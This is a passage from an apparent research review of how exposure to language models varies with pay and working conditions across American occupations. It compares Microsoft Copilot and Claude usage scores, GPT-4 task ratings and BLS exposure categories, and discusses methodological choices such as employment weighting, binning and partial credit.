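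The averages for occupational groups show where the link breaks down.

| Occupational group | Coverage | AI applicability score |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Sales | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Business and financial operations | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Management | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Legal | 0.33 | 0.13 |
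| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Sales and office support employ over 31 million Americans at relatively low wages and score about as high as computing. Management, law and healthcare include many of the best-paid occupations, but all three score below food service.

Wages are more closely related to what the AI does than to what users are trying to do. When every occupation counts equally, the correlation with wages is 0.32 for AI actions and 0.17 for user goals. Part of this difference probably comes from the method, because only the AI-action score leaves out physical tasks. This lowers the scores of manual jobs, many of which pay poorly.

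In the same unweighted data, the correlation is stronger without the top tenth of earners. This fits the dip in beta among the jobs that need the most preparation. Both usage and ratings suggest that exposure stops rising somewhere below the top of the pay scale.

The correlation of 0.13 may be somewhat too low, because some of the scores look wrong. Legal support workers, a group that includes paralegals, have an average score of 0.06, the same as agricultural workers, although paralegals spend much of their day on research and drafting. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge noise in the links between activities and occupations, and random errors of this kind pull a correlation towards zero.

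The average score also rose during the study, mainly because people brought a wider range of tasks to Copilot. At the start, 20 kinds of user goal made up three quarters of all activity, and nine months later 28 did. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the wider range to new users, since other research on the same chatbot found that individual users narrowed their range over time. A low score in 2024 could therefore mean that few people in an occupation had tried the chatbot yet.

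### Workplace conversations in 2026

Models have improved greatly since 2024, and Bing Copilot was a consumer product. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy for their staff and which can draw on an organisation's files and emails. They scored work activities using a sample of 105,000 conversations from one week in February 2026. They estimate that 82% to 89% of the use was for work.

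The scores fall into two groups. Job families that mainly involve handling information score at least 0.40, with computing highest at 0.64, and those that mainly involve physical work score 0.25 or less. Office support scores 0.55, the same as art, design and media. Counts and colleagues report results by job family, not by pay, but this tie is another case of lower-paid clerical work scoring as high as creative professions.

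Computing's score rose from 0.29 in the earlier study to 0.64, but this doesn't mean that AI became twice as applicable, because the two studies used different samples and different models to classify conversations. The score also depends heavily on how many activities pass the threshold.

Even in white-collar industries, employees used the chatbot for only part of their work. Counts and colleagues estimated that activities rarely seen in the conversations make up 37% of the work in banking, 47% in consulting and 57% in manufacturing. In banking, these activities included negotiating contracts. Some of this work is physical, but much of it in banking and consulting is skilled office work that people did without AI or with some other tool.

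Editing documents made up 22% of what users sought help with, far more than its share of the work in these industries according to O\*NET. Bankers and engineers edit documents, but O\*NET mostly lists editing as a task for people such as copy editors. A score that uses O\*NET to assign activities to occupations will therefore attribute much of this use to a few writing jobs and too little to other occupations.

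### Anthropic's observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) is the Anthropic study that found the 47% difference in earnings mentioned at the start. It uses a different score, observed exposure, based on Claude conversations from August and November 2025. The score also includes requests that companies' software sends to Claude automatically. It gives more weight to automating use, where Claude completes a task, than to augmenting use, where a person and Claude work on it together.

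Steele and Cruz set out the calculation. A task scores zero unless it meets two conditions: Eloundou and colleagues must have rated it E1 or E2, and it must account for at least 0.0025% of Claude traffic, or about 100 queries. A task that meets both conditions scores:

Task exposure = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

A task scores 0.5 if people only work on it together with Claude, and 1 if they always hand it over to Claude. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

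A hypothetical job has four tasks. Data entry takes 40% of the time, and 80% of the Claude use for it is automation, so it scores 0.9. Report writing takes 30% of the time, and 20% of the Claude use for it is automation, so it scores 0.6. Scheduling takes 20% and is feasible, but hardly anyone uses Claude for it, so it scores 0. Moving boxes takes the remaining 10% and also scores 0. The job's observed exposure is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the first three tasks were all feasible for a chatbot alone, a beta score weighted by time would be 0.9.

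The actual gaps between time-weighted beta and observed exposure are usually wider. In computing occupations, time-weighted beta is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. According to Steele and Cruz, the average occupation scores only 0.08. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, because Claude users too rarely asked for help with those occupations' tasks.

The 47% difference in earnings is between unexposed workers and the most exposed quarter, using data from the months before ChatGPT's release. People with graduate degrees made up 17.4% of the most exposed group and 4.5% of the unexposed one. The comparison leaves out everyone in between, so it mainly contrasts office work with in-person work and can't show whether exposure keeps rising from clerks to professionals. It may not rise consistently, since the three most exposed occupations are computer programmers, customer service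 representatives and data entry keyers.

### How far the usage scores are independent

Observed exposure can't independently confirm the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, because its feasibility condition relies on them. About 44% of O\*NET tasks are rated E0, and these score zero however often people use Claude for them. If the 2023 raters wrongly rated many tasks in low-paid jobs E0, observed exposure would contain the same error and make the wage gradient look steeper than it is.

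Massenkoff and McCrory offer a better test of the ratings, because they looked at Claude usage before applying the filter. Tasks rated as ones a chatbot alone could speed up made up 68% of usage, and tasks rated infeasible made up only 3%. The raters were therefore right about most of what people now do with Claude. But a task needs only 0.0025% of usage to count, so that 3%, if spread evenly, could lift as many as 1,200 of the roughly 18,000 tasks over the threshold.

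The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slightly slower job growth to 2034 in occupations with higher observed exposure, the measure that includes usage. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such relationship for the ratings alone. This is agreement between two forecasts of a sort, though, and not yet evidence of actual job losses.

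Microsoft's score treats private conversations much like work, whereas Anthropic's measure counts only work-related use. This probably helps to explain the flatter wage gradient in Microsoft's score. Preparing food passes Microsoft's threshold as a user goal, and cooks and food preparation workers average 0.15, above top executives at 0.11. In Anthropic's measure, cooks score zero. Many of the people asking Copilot about food were presumably cooking at home. In Anthropic's more recent data, over 80% of the conversations in which Claude produced a recipe were personal.

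The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now uses both the Microsoft and Anthropic scores. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, from August 2026, sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. BLS converted five scores into percentile ranks, then took one median of the three theoretical scores (AIOE, the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and a score by Eisfeldt and co-authors) and another of the Microsoft and Anthropic scores. It grouped occupations that were similar on both medians.

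Three of the five sources depend on the 2023 definition of exposure from Eloundou and colleagues, so the five provide less evidence than their number suggests. Eisfeldt and co-authors had GPT-3.5 rate tasks by the same rules, and Anthropic's score includes the original ratings as a filter. BLS cautions that its categories do not forecast wages or employment and do not separate automation from augmentation.

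### Pay in the Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. A language model matches each work conversation to an O\*NET task, and so to the occupation that typically involves it. The wages in these reports are typical wages for the matched occupation, and the users' actual earnings are unknown.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) measured how much computing the conversations used by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations typically used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the lowest-paid third. Marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, for example, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as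 statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens.

About 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens comes from the kind of output, because better-paid occupations more often need outputs such as apps, which take a lot of computing. The finding concerns how intensively people use Claude when they use it, not how much of their work involves it. A lawyer might have one very long conversation a month and do everything else without AI.

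Work requests made at night and on weekends also tend to relate to better-paid occupations, even when computing jobs are excluded. Anthropic suggests that well-paid people may be more likely to work outside normal hours.

Earlier figures show the gap in pay narrowing slightly. Built In's *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job* cites index data showing that the average hourly wage attached to tasks on Claude's website fell from $49.30 in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. This was a drop from about 32% to 28% above the $37.30 average for all American workers. The June report likewise notes that the newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work.

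Programming accounts for a good part of what remains. Computing occupations pay well and make up roughly 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of American employment, so an average over conversations gives programmers far more weight than an average over workers would. The average over conversations is good evidence that Claude's use is concentrated in well-paid work, but weaker evidence that people in well-paid occupations in general use it more.

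### Automating and augmenting use

High exposure would be less worrying for specialists if better-paid people mostly worked alongside AI while it took over lower-paid people's tasks entirely. Steele and Cruz found that, among occupations with heavy Claude use in August 2025, those where people more often worked alongside Claude paid modestly more. They add that this pattern may not last, because it depends on the habits each field develops.

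The June 2026 report partly supports them. In conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn as in the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. People doing highly paid work got more text from Claude while staying involved, which Anthropic considers closer to augmentation than to displacement.

Other results in the same report point the other way. Anthropic rated how much users left Claude to decide in each conversation, from 1 to 5. The kinds of output for which users left more to Claude tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. Better-paid occupations need such outputs more often, so some of their most demanding work may also be the work they delegate most.

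The comparison by wage also leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming and other long tasks. People delegate more in Claude Code than in chat. The typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single instruction from a person. About two thirds of the difference in autonomy comes from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task, and the rest comes from differences in what they make. Programming is well paid, so data from chats alone probably understate how much highly paid work people delegate.

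Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft found that pay is more closely related to AI actions than to user goals. This does not by itself show more automation in well-paid jobs, because AI actions include explaining and advising, which help a person do the work. The researchers do expect people in media and finance to delegate relatively more, and people in food service to use AI more as an assistant. But they warn against reading a high AI-action score as a prediction of lost jobs or lower wages.

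The evidence that augmentation is more common in higher-paid occupations is weak. The differences are small and come from one company's users, and the shift towards tools like Claude Code could reverse them in the occupations that use the models most.

### Who is having the conversations

Each company has records of only its own users, and people use the services for different things. Counts and colleagues found that people used Microsoft 365 Copilot relatively more for making decisions and analysing data, and ChatGPT relatively more for creative thinking. Claude's users do far more programming. A score based on any one service therefore partly reflects who chose that service. Programming made up a falling share of requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot during 2025, possibly because programmers had moved to specialised tools, which would make their use of AI appear to fall while it was growing.

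Private use complicates the records of every service. Counts and colleagues quote an estimate that only 27% of ChatGPT use is for work. Anthropic (2026) began separating work, personal and educational use in its January report, which covers conversations from November 2025. In the June report, personal use made up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. A model has to infer the purpose from the text, which is hard for some requests. Translations, for instance, divide almost equally between work and personal use.

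Even a correctly labelled work conversation doesn't reveal the user's job. When somebody asks Claude to correct a spreadsheet formula, the classifier can identify the task, but the person could be an accountant or a head teacher. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to samples of the respondents' conversations. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Anthropic concludes that managers mostly use Claude for tasks other than management.

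This mismatch could distort the wage gradient. If a well-paid manager's request for help with an email counts as secretarial work, the scores will understate AI use among the well-paid and overstate it among secretaries. This may partly explain managers' low scores in Microsoft's data. However, the secretary may still be the one at risk, because the manager no longer needs to ask the secretary for help with the email, and usage data can't show this.

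The survey also asked people how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Respondents in occupations with higher observed exposure gave higher estimates, which lends the ranking some support. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Since pay usually rises with experience, the better-paid people within an occupation may be less exposed than their junior colleagues, even if better-paid occupations are more exposed than lower-paid ones.

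People who delegated more to Claude were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job prospects. This may be because people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more, though the result barely changed when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude. The respondents were far from typical workers, since roughly 30% had computing jobs, only 12% were women, and Anthropic excluded infrequent users.

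Surveys of the general workforce avoid these selection problems and show much lower use. Counts and colleagues cite the Real-Time Population Survey, in which 23% of American workers used AI for work every week in 2024 and 9% every day. They also cite a 2025 Gallup poll, in which 40% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, about twice the share in 2023. In the same poll, 19% used it weekly and 8% daily. Gallup's weekly figure is probably lower because the two surveys differ, not because use fell.

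These totals show that about four in five American employees did not use AI at work even once a week in 2025, so the usage scores for many occupations came from a small minority of the people in them, or from people who did some other job. The totals don't show how use varies with pay, and they are older than the workplace conversations from 2026.

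## Routine and hazardous work compared with specialised work

A correlation between exposure and pay can't show whether specialists are more exposed than people in repetitive or dangerous jobs, because pay is a poor guide to working conditions. Elevator installers, who do heavy work at heights, averaged $109,820 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Preschool teachers averaged $43,030, and few people would call their work hazardous. A fair comparison therefore requires measuring working conditions directly.

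### Exposure and working conditions

Yu did this by combining the 21 O\*NET ratings into a score for each of 754 occupations, which cover 92% of American employees. Eight ratings concern danger, such as hazardous equipment, infections and high places. Eight concern dirty or uncomfortable surroundings, such as contaminants, noise and extreme temperatures. The other five concern "dull" work: repetitive motions, repeated tasks, a pace set by machines, and limited freedom to make decisions (two ratings).

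Yu averaged the ratings within each group and gave the three groups equal weight in a composite score. A high score means that more of these conditions are present, not that workers dislike them. The danger ratings track real hazards to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.555 with a rough measure of fatal injuries across 170 occupations.

Yu then compared the scores with GPT-4's beta ratings and with AIOE. The main analysis compared occupations within the same broad family, such as construction or healthcare, and counted every occupation equally.

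| Working conditions | Coefficient for beta | Coefficient for AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 conditions | −0.350 (−0.470 to −0.229) | −0.528 (−0.715 to −0.341) |
| All 21, adjusted for physical demands, preparation and pay | −0.095 (−0.214 to 0.023) | −0.186 (−0.320 to −0.052) |
| Repetition and machine pace only | −0.102 (−0.233 to 0.028) | Negative, interval excludes zero |
| Limited discretion only | −0.334 (−0.452 to −0.216) | Negative, interval excludes zero |

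A coefficient of −0.350 means that an occupation one standard deviation higher in exposure typically scores 0.35 standard deviations lower on the conditions. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well. If an interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no relationship.

More exposed occupations therefore tend to have better conditions on both measures. Of the 377 occupations with worse conditions than the median, 300 have a beta at or below the median. The relationship is stronger when Yu compares occupations across the whole economy (−0.674 for beta and −0.793 for AIOE), because much of the difference lies between occupational families such as office work and construction. It is weaker within families when larger occupations are given more weight (−0.285 and −0.425).

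Most of the relationship between beta and working conditions reflects physical demands rather than danger or dirt as such. When Yu added a separate score for climbing, crouching, bending and standing, the coefficient shrank from −0.343 to −0.093 in the 736 occupations with complete data. Adding education, training and pay then barely changed it. Among equally physical jobs, beta accounts for only about 1% of the remaining variation in conditions, so a job's hazards are a poor guide to its exposure to language models. With AIOE, a weaker relationship remains after the same adjustments. Yu cautions that none of this shows cause and effect, and that the physical demands overlap with some of the 21 conditions.

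On both exposure measures, 286 occupations have worse working conditions than the median and exposure at or below the median. They include construction labourers, heavy truck drivers, nursing assistants and housekeeping cleaners, and account for 41 million jobs. The median wage across these occupations is $45,720. Another 286 occupations, with 54.5 million jobs, have the opposite combination. The remaining 34 million jobs, about a quarter of the total, are in occupations that fit neither description.

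### Why "repetitive" is too broad a category

The last two rows of the table split dull work into repetition and lack of discretion. With beta, occupations where people have little say over their tasks and priorities clearly tend to be less exposed, but the relationship between repetition and exposure is weak and its interval includes zero. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two intervals overlap slightly and Yu did not test whether the coefficients differ. With AIOE, more repetitive occupations do have lower exposure.

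The weak result for repetition makes sense if repetitive jobs differ widely in their exposure to language models. Entering invoices and packing boxes are both repetitive, but a language model can help far more with the invoices. A single coefficient for both kinds of job can be near zero even if one kind is highly exposed and the other hardly at all. Any general claim that language models threaten or spare repetitive work would then be wrong about one of them.

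Yu's ratings don't separate repetitive information handling from repetitive movement, but the measures used in Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) do. Across 681 occupations, after accounting for seven other exposure measures, Schaal's exposure score rises slightly with a job's routine cognitive content (0.047 points per standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 2) and falls slightly with its routine manual content (0.044 points per standard deviation).

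Studies often use "routine" to mean only routine manual work. *From Exposure to Adoption* describes refuse workers and food preparation assistants as routine occupations and places them among the least exposed in Europe. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) likewise found very low average beta scores in American job advertisements for textile pressers (0.057), dishwashers (0.041) and refuse collectors (0.035). These findings are about manual jobs and don't extend to clerks.

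Some skilled jobs also have low exposure. The ten lowest-scoring occupations in the same advertisements include nuclear technicians (0.042) and people who repair railway signals and track switches (0.023). Both jobs require technical training, and mistakes in either can be dangerous.

### Routine office work

The ILO's 2025 index places clerical jobs among the most exposed. It sorts occupations into four levels by how automatable their tasks are (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*). About 25% of workers worldwide have jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest level.

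UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) lists data entry, document formatting and scheduling among the clerical tasks that AI can already do efficiently. Women hold many clerical jobs, so jobs at the highest exposure level make up 9.6% of women's employment in high-income countries, nearly three times the share for men. Yu's American data show a similar imbalance. Among the occupations Yu could match to demographic data, women hold 56% of jobs in the group with better conditions and higher exposure, and 37% in the group with worse conditions and lower exposure.

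The ILO's researchers expect most of these jobs to change rather than disappear, since few consist entirely of tasks that AI can do. They warn that partial automation could still leave clerks with fewer responsibilities, stagnant wages and less job security.

Clerical work also scores high on most other measures of exposure. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, averaged several exposure scores and found that business and finance, computing, sales, and office support ranked highest. Office support also ranks near the top on Frey and Osborne's older score. Clerks thus appear highly exposed both to the automation economists expected before language models and to language models themselves.

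Henseke and colleagues describe the British pattern as the opposite of earlier automation, which mainly affected routine manual and clerical work. Their figures support this for machine operatives but not for clerical workers, whose occupational group is almost as exposed as senior managers and professionals. That group also includes junior managers and associate professionals, so clerical workers' own exposure could be somewhat higher or lower.

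Microsoft's data show a similar divide among the four jobs that illustrated the task view at the start, with only the routine office job standing out. Tomlinson and colleagues report an average AI applicability score of 0.24 for financial clerks, who include bookkeepers. The average is 0.13 for the group that includes physicians, 0.13 for motor vehicle operators and 0.11 for assemblers.

Some specialists score higher than these clerks, including computing workers at 0.29 and university teachers at 0.31. But information and record clerks, a group that includes customer service representatives, score 0.33, and lawyers and judges score 0.17. Language models are therefore more relevant to many specialists than to assemblers or refuse collectors, but not consistently more relevant than they are to clerks. The recent fall in young workers in exposed occupations was also in clerical and customer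 service jobs, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025).

### Physical work and pay in single occupations

Single occupations show the divide more plainly than group averages do. The table combines Microsoft's scores with American pay.

| Occupation | AI applicability score | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 0.408 | $46,590 |
| Telemarketers | 0.404 | Below average |
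| Management analysts | 0.353 | $113,790 |
| Market research analysts | 0.350 | $89,490 |
| Helpers of painters and plasterers | 0.027 | $42,440 |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 0.026 | Far above average |
| Hazardous materials removal workers | 0.022 | $49,450 |
| Pile driver operators | 0.000 | Above average |

The pay figures are May 2025 averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, except the figure for hazardous materials removal workers, which is a median from O\*NET OnLine's *National Wages 47-4041.00*.

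In this table, scores are much more closely related to whether the work is physical than to how much it pays. Customer service representatives earn about as much as hazardous materials removal workers but score almost 19 times as high. Management analysts earn more than twice as much as customer service representatives but score slightly lower. Surgeons score nearly the same as painters' helpers, despite having far higher pay and more training.

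The comparison exaggerates the divide, because all eight occupations come from the top 40 or bottom 40 of the Microsoft list. Many jobs lie between these extremes and combine physical work with office work. Registered nurses, for example, treat patients and keep records.

Part of the divide also comes from the method, because the AI-action half of the score leaves out physical tasks. Fast food cooks, for example, rank at the 83rd percentile for user goals but at the 6th for AI actions.

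But the rule can't explain the lowest scores. The overall score averages the two halves, so a hazardous materials worker with a score of 0.022 can have a user-goal score of at most 0.044. Copilot's users rarely sought help with the main activities of this job. The same calculation gives at most 0.052 for oral surgeons, though surgeons may use specialised medical tools that Microsoft's data don't cover.

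Working in person differs somewhat from doing physical work. Passenger attendants score 0.376 and concierges 0.372, although both usually meet their customers face to face. Much of their work is answering questions and giving information, which a chatbot can also do. An employer might still want a person at the desk, but the score doesn't measure that.

### Why physical work scores low

Physical work scores low partly because of what researchers set out to measure. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) notes that language-model measures largely exclude physical tasks by design. The instructions for beta assigned no exposure to physical tasks such as lifting a pipe, which a text model can't do.

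But physical work is also difficult for computers for reasons unrelated to these scores. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out what is now called Moravec's paradox: machines often do well at tasks people find hard, such as calculation, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup. In 2016, for example, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, while robots still struggled with ordinary housework.

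Schaal offers an evolutionary explanation. Humans evolved perception and movement over a very long time, so nearly everyone is good at them and they seem effortless. Mathematics and programming are recent by comparison, and people differ greatly in how well they do them. Human brains may therefore not be especially efficient at tasks that feel difficult, which would make it easier for machines to match people at them.

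Schaal turned this idea into an exposure index with four parts:

- **Performance variance:** how much people differ in their ability to do the task, as a sign of how recently the skill evolved.
- **Data abundance:** how much digital data there is from which a model could learn the task.
- **Tacit knowledge:** how far the task depends on experience that people can't easily put into words.
- **Algorithmic gap:** how far the human brain has a natural advantage at the task.

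Three language models rated more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks on each part, and Schaal averaged the results. The five lowest-scoring occupations all involve heavy or hazardous work: riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, furnace-lining repairers, and oil and gas labourers. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers score highest. The index generally rises with wages and correlates at 0.72 with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

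This agreement supports the theory less than it seems to. Language models did all the rating, and people didn't check their answers. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated only about 60% of tasks successfully and produced some odd results, such as high exposure for almost any job with "technician" in its title. Schaal also describes the relationship between tacit knowledge and wages as positive in some places and negative in others, so it's unclear from the paper whether tacit knowledge protects better-paid workers.

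Schaal hopes the index will stay valid as AI improves, because it doesn't depend on what current models can do. That seems optimistic for at least one part of the index, the amount of data about physical tasks, which can grow as companies record people and robots at work. Evolution may explain why movement is hard to engineer, but engineers may still succeed.

### Robots, driverless vehicles and management software

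Occupations with low exposure scores for language models can still be exposed to other technologies. Operators of water and wastewater treatment plants score 0.000 in Microsoft's data on chatbot use, but wastewater operators rank first on Webb's measure, which is based on AI patents.

Routine manual workers have already lost jobs and pay to machines. Schaal summarises a 2020 study of industrial robots by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who studied actual losses rather than exposure scores. They compared American local labour markets and estimated that one additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

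Older robots worked best on repetitive operations in orderly settings such as factories, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which warns against assuming that humanoid robots will have the same effects. Newer robots may affect different jobs because developers now control some of them with large general-purpose AI models. *How exposed is work to robotics?* treats the question of which occupations these robots will affect most as open, and estimates each occupation's exposure to them from the abilities it requires.

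Judgements about physical work can quickly become outdated, as driving shows. Autor and colleagues expected in 2003 that computers would have little effect on truck drivers, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. A driverless truck would take over a truck driver's main task, but the driver's language-model score would stay low because that score mostly reflects tasks such as paperwork and communication. The same is true of the 780,000 Americans who operate forklifts and similar vehicles, whose score in Microsoft's data is only 0.013.

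Automating the main task would not necessarily eliminate the whole job. Machines that seem to work by themselves still need people to install, clean, repair and remotely supervise them, though these may not be the people who did the original work, and they may be in different places. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, stable employment can also hide the fact that an occupation is closing to new entrants.

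Software can also change physical work without doing any of it. In algorithmic management, a program assigns tasks, sets schedules or monitors performance. Housekeeping cleaners score 0.008 on Microsoft's measure, close to the lowest possible, yet Yu cites research in hotels where software assigns each cleaner's rooms and their order, which can affect cleaners' workload and their control over the day. Workers in less exposed jobs are already more likely to have little say over how they work, so such software could worsen a problem many of them already face.

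UN News reports that 11% of jobs in low-income countries are exposed to generative AI, compared with 34% in high-income countries, but the ILO's researchers caution that lower exposure does not mean lower risk. Even small changes could destabilise vulnerable industries where workers have little legal protection or access to digital technology.

Low exposure also means that language models bring little relief to people in hazardous jobs. Yu gives the example of an AI dispatch assistant that helps plan a driver's route but does not make the driving safer. Workers also may not want a machine to take over the physical part of their job. In earlier research that Yu cites, assembly workers valued some physical and social aspects of their work, and wanted fewer safety problems and less rushing.

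## How choices in the measure change the wage correlation

The correlation between exposure and pay is about 0.42 in ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, but only 0.13 in Microsoft's chatbot records. The two teams measured different things and used different methods to turn their measurements into a single number. Some of these choices change how steeply exposure rises with pay, while others change only how clear the trend looks.

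### Counting occupations or counting workers

An unweighted correlation counts every occupation equally, whatever its size. The United States has about 2.9 million customer service representatives and about 2,200 mathematicians, but both occupations would count the same. Weighting by employment counts each occupation in proportion to the number of people who work in it, which can change the correlation.

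| Job | Pay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | 0.1 |
| B | $40,000 | 0.6 |
| C | $80,000 | 0.5 |
| D | $100,000 | 0.7 |

When each job counts once, the correlation is 0.70. Weighting jobs by employment can change it even though each job's pay and exposure stay the same. If B employs seven times as many people as each of the others, the correlation halves to 0.35, because B has low pay but high exposure. If A is the large job instead, the correlation rises to 0.84, because A has both low pay and low exposure.

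In the data from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, weighting by employment raises the correlation between exposure and wages across 767 occupations from 0.417 to 0.485. A likely reason is that several very large, low-paid occupations, such as janitors, housekeeping cleaners and fast food cooks, have an exposure score of zero. Some other large, low-paid occupations have much higher scores, such as customer service representatives (0.567) and general office clerks (0.571), but evidently not enough to reverse the effect.

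In Microsoft's data, the correlation with wages is 0.13 when occupations are weighted by employment. The unweighted correlations for user goals and AI actions are both higher. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the large, low-paid sales and office support occupations. They suggest that earlier studies may have found stronger correlations partly because those studies didn't weight by employment.

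Weighting can't explain the gap between their result and the ratings. With weights, the correlation is 0.13 for Microsoft's score and 0.485 for the ratings, further apart than without them. The comparison is rough, since the figure for the ratings uses the logarithm of wages and Tomlinson and colleagues refer simply to average wages. But most of the gap must come from the scores. The ratings put computing occupations (0.74 on average) far above sales occupations (0.46), while Microsoft's score is 0.29 for both.

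There are reasonable arguments for either method. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the boundaries between occupations are partly arbitrary. The official classification has separate entries for short-order, restaurant, institutional and fast food cooks, but a single entry for maids and housekeeping cleaners, so an unweighted correlation counts cooks several times. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* uses equal weights when it combines occupations into broad groups, so the resulting score describes the kinds of work in a group and doesn't change when employers hire or dismiss people.

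Weighting occupations by employment is the more natural way to test whether better-paid workers are more exposed, because the question is about people. However, one badly scored occupation can distort the result if it is large enough.

### What bin averages hide

Binned scatterplots plot the average for each group of occupations, which hides the exceptions within the group. Suppose three low-paid jobs have exposures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7, and three well-paid jobs have exposures of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. A binned scatterplot shows only the averages, 0.3 for the low-paid jobs and 0.5 for the well-paid ones, so readers can't see that one of the low-paid jobs is more exposed than two of the well-paid ones.

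Averaging more occupations in each bin raises the correlation sharply. A correlation of 0.417 leaves about 83% of the variation in exposure unrelated to pay. Sorting 767 occupations by wage into 20 bins puts about 38 in each. Averaging within each bin divides the unrelated variation by 38, from 83% to about 2% of the original total, but keeps most of the variation related to pay. If the underlying relationship were a straight line, the 20 averages would have a correlation of roughly √(17/(17 + 2)), or about 0.94.

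The binned averages rise about as fast as the original points, so binning doesn't make the gradient steeper. It is a fair way to show how exposure changes with pay on average, but it doesn't show how well pay predicts the exposure of a particular job.

Tomlinson and colleagues avoid this by plotting every occupation as well as the averages. They found that weighting by employment made the averages much less regular, probably because a few huge occupations dominate their bins. Their data cover about 150 million workers, so a bin with a twentieth of them would hold 7.5 million. Customer service representatives alone would make up well over a third of that bin.

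### Credit for software that nobody has built

Beta counts a task as half exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes only with extra software. The weight of one half is a convention, and *Who Counts as Exposed?*, published in November 2026, shows how much the results depend on it. For its new index, seven freely downloadable models rated 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. They were told to assume an AI system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software, but has no special connection to an employer's own systems.

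The table shows how many American workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5, given different amounts of credit for tasks that need extra software or the ability to interpret images. The last two columns use the new index, with and without an adjustment to match Claude usage.

| Credit | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New index, unadjusted | New index, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
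| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The 2023 ratings are the most sensitive to how much credit this intermediate class gets, because GPT-4 put 41% of tasks there, while the newer models put only 12% to 24%. Both versions of the new index count more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do when the class gets no credit, and fewer when it gets full credit. Headline counts of exposed workers therefore depend heavily on a choice that most readers never hear about.

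The credit also changes the gradient. In GPT-4's 2023 ratings, the gap between jobs needing over four years of preparation and jobs needing 3–12 months comes almost entirely from this credit. In the human ratings, the gap is 0.16 with no credit, 0.27 with half credit and 0.38 with full credit. These figures compare preparation, not pay, but the two are closely related, so counting only what a plain chatbot can do gives a flatter gradient.

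*Who Counts as Exposed?* argues that no data can settle how much credit to give exposure that depends on other software or on images, because the right amount depends on what the index is for. Henseke and colleagues do provide some relevant evidence, from estimates of how strongly British workers' reported use of AI was related to direct exposure and to this indirect exposure. For their main rater, the relationship was about a third as strong for indirect exposure as for direct exposure, which suggests a credit of about 0.33 instead of 0.5.

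That estimate is imprecise, and six of the nine raters gave results compatible with 0.5. Switching to the estimated credit made almost no difference to how well the index predicted AI use. The result is also about use in 2023 and 2024, so a government planning retraining for the next decade might reasonably give more credit to software that companies are likely to build.

### Calibration to one company's users

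Researchers can also calibrate an exposure score by adjusting it to match observed use of AI. For the new index, researchers looked for the weighted average of the seven models' ratings that came closest to Anthropic's task-level measure of Claude usage. They wanted to correct ratings that exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

Calibrating the models' weighted average ratings to recorded Claude usage produced very low scores, because only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded usage. The fit gave 51% of the weight to Qwen3, the model with the lowest ratings, and none to two of the others.

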